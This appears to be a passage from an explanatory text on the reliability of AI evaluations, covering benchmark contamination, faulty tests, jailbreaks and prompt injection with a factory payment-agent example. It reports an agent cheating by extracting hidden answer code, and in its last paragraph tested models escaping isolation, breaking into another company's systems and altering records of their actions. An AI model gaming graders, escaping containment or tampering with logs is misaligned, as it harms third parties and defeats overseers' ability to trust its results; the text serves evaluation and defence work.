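One was memorisation. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem statement never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning included information about it from the project's release notes. The audit showed that models had seen some tasks,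 but it did not measure how much this raised their scores.

The other problem was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the report did not mention. OpenAI had selected tasks that the model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

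Memorisation raises scores and tests that reject correct repairs lower them, but the two effects do not simply cancel out, because a model that has seen the original repair can supply the function name that the faulty test requires. Among strong models, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

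OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after about five months. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers found 249 (34.1%). The audit looked for faulty tasks, not memorisation. In February, OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but it was rarer, and no model could recite a complete repair.

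The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 27.4% were broken, at least 7.7 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks, even if the model passed all the sound ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete repairs could pass, so a faulty benchmark can raise a score as well as lower it.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than being useful. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared automated grading with the judgement of project maintainers. It warned that a naive reading of benchmark scores may overestimate how useful agents are.

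### Passing the grader without doing the task

An agent can also exploit a grader's weaknesses. METR normally measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

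METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more of it than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

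| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The standard method may underestimate the model because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

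This resembles overfitting because the score overstates how well the agent does the work. If developers train an agent by rewarding it whenever programmed checks pass, training favours anything that passes them, including cheating. The total overstatement then has two parts:

training score − true success on new tasks = (training score − score on new tasks) + (score on new tasks − true success on new tasks)

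Suppose an agent passes 90% of its training tasks and 88% of new ones, but a careful reviewer finds that it properly completed only 70% of the new ones. Overfitting to the training tasks accounts for 2 points of the 20-point gap between 90% and 70%, and the grader's passing of improperly completed tasks accounts for the other 18. A held-out test with the same kind of grader would reveal only the 2 points.

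This behaviour therefore differs from overfitting in the way that matters most to a tester. An overfitted rule stops working on new data, but an agent that has learned to look for flaws in graders can do so on every new task. More training tasks would not help if their graders had the same flaws. The behaviour is closer to the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues described, which also keep working on an ordinary held-out test. How often an agent cheats can also depend on the wording of the task, not only on the model.

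Angulo and colleagues would classify extracting hidden source code as acquired contamination, because the model learned the answer during the test. They reserve "grader gaming" for actions that change how the grader treats an answer that is already fixed. Better isolation can prevent acquired contamination, but preventing grader gaming requires a better grader.

A model can also memorise a grader's rules. Qin and colleagues tested whether models stated requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Another model judged what counted as a hidden requirement,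 so the totals are approximate.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Adversarial inputs to language models fall into two main groups, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak makes a model produce something its developers intended it to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into material that the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email. A supplier could try this on the factory's payment agent by putting instructions in a delivery note. The attack is possible because the model receives its user's instructions and the supplier's text as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable barrier between them.

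Neither attack has to stay close to an ordinary input, so testers limit what the attacker controls and how many attempts the attacker gets, rather than the size of the change. They also need a rule for when an attack has succeeded, such as "the agent paid an account that the factory had not approved".

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have fared much like the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

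*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack complete AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. When the researchers reused the strongest attacks, nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the prohibited actions within 10 to 100 queries. The 3% is a rate per attempt and includes many weak attempts, so it is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

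*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the models.

Defences can still make attacks much harder. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added separate models that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. These cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic, the company behind the work, then invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight, after the group had spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total.

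### Does scale help?

Some evidence suggests that these failures shrink as models grow. Hugh Zhang and colleagues found little overfitting in the strongest models of 2024. Mistral Large was the only model in its family that showed no overfitting, and they thought it unlikely that the company had kept test data out of the training set for its largest model alone. They concluded that a sufficiently strong model learns to solve problems of the kind in the test, even if its training data also included the test itself. OpenAI adds that stronger models make it easier to find faults in benchmarks.

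Other evidence suggests the opposite. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* argues that contamination has a greater effect on larger models because they can memorise more text word for word. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden requirements more often than its predecessor, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than older models. In the competition with 22 agents, robustness had little connection with a model's size or general ability.

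Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. A model that solves 95% of new arithmetic problems can gain at most 5 points from having seen the test, so the gap between its test score and its score on new problems will be small however much it has memorised. Scale therefore seems to help most on tasks that a model can nearly master. A stronger agent may also be better at finding flaws in a grader. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because developers also change the data and training methods. The evidence therefore does not justify relaxing a test for a larger model.

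### What testers can claim

No verifier can prove that every possible delivery note is harmless to the factory's payment agent. Testers can instead report a failure rate and the attack effort that produced it. For example, ten paid attackers who could write any delivery note and see the agent's replies might obtain 6 unauthorised payments in 3,000 attempts, a rate of 0.2% per attempt. At that rate, if attempts succeed independently, a supplier who sends 500 such notes has a 63% chance of obtaining at least one unauthorised payment. The true figure could be higher, because attackers learn from their failures, or lower if the agent keeps rejecting the same kind of note. Even if all 3,000 attempts failed, the result would apply only to these attackers and this version of the agent.

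Ordinary reliability figures need the same care, because a supplier could truthfully advertise either how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts or how often it succeeds every time. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that programming agents are two to three times more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts than to succeed in all three. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once 97% of the time and all three times 34% of the time.

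Few publications give enough detail to interpret such figures. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 41 documents that report test results. Only 13% stated how much effort went into getting the model's best performance, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The two readers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the 13% is rough.

Private and freshly written tests provide better evidence than old public ones. Scale AI reports on its *SWE-Bench Pro* page that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of public tasks but 14.9% of those based on private company code. The private tasks may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked for memorisation by asking three leading models to fill in missing parts of test questions. The models guessed correctly much less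 often for newly generated questions than for existing benchmarks. Private tests can still lose their value, because testing a commercial model requires sending the questions to the developer's servers. Hugh Zhang and colleagues withheld some of their problems for this reason.

The factory can also limit what the agent can do. A conventional program could refuse to pay any account not already on file, and require a manager's signature for payments above €10,000. A delivery note might still fool the agent, but the note could not change those rules. Engineers can read and test this program as they do the weight check.

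Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system sets its plan from the user's request before the model reads any outside text, then uses ordinary code to control where information from that text may go. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test while guaranteeing protection against certain attacks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The guarantees do not cover false information, so a supplier could still get a wrong amount paid to an approved account.

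Such limits work only if the agent cannot bypass them. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. The models also altered some records of their own actions. The testers had relaxed the models' safety settings, and one incident is not enough to tell how often this happens. Even so, the factory should keep its payment rules and logs on a system that the agent cannot modify, and have its testers try to break into that system using the agent's own access.
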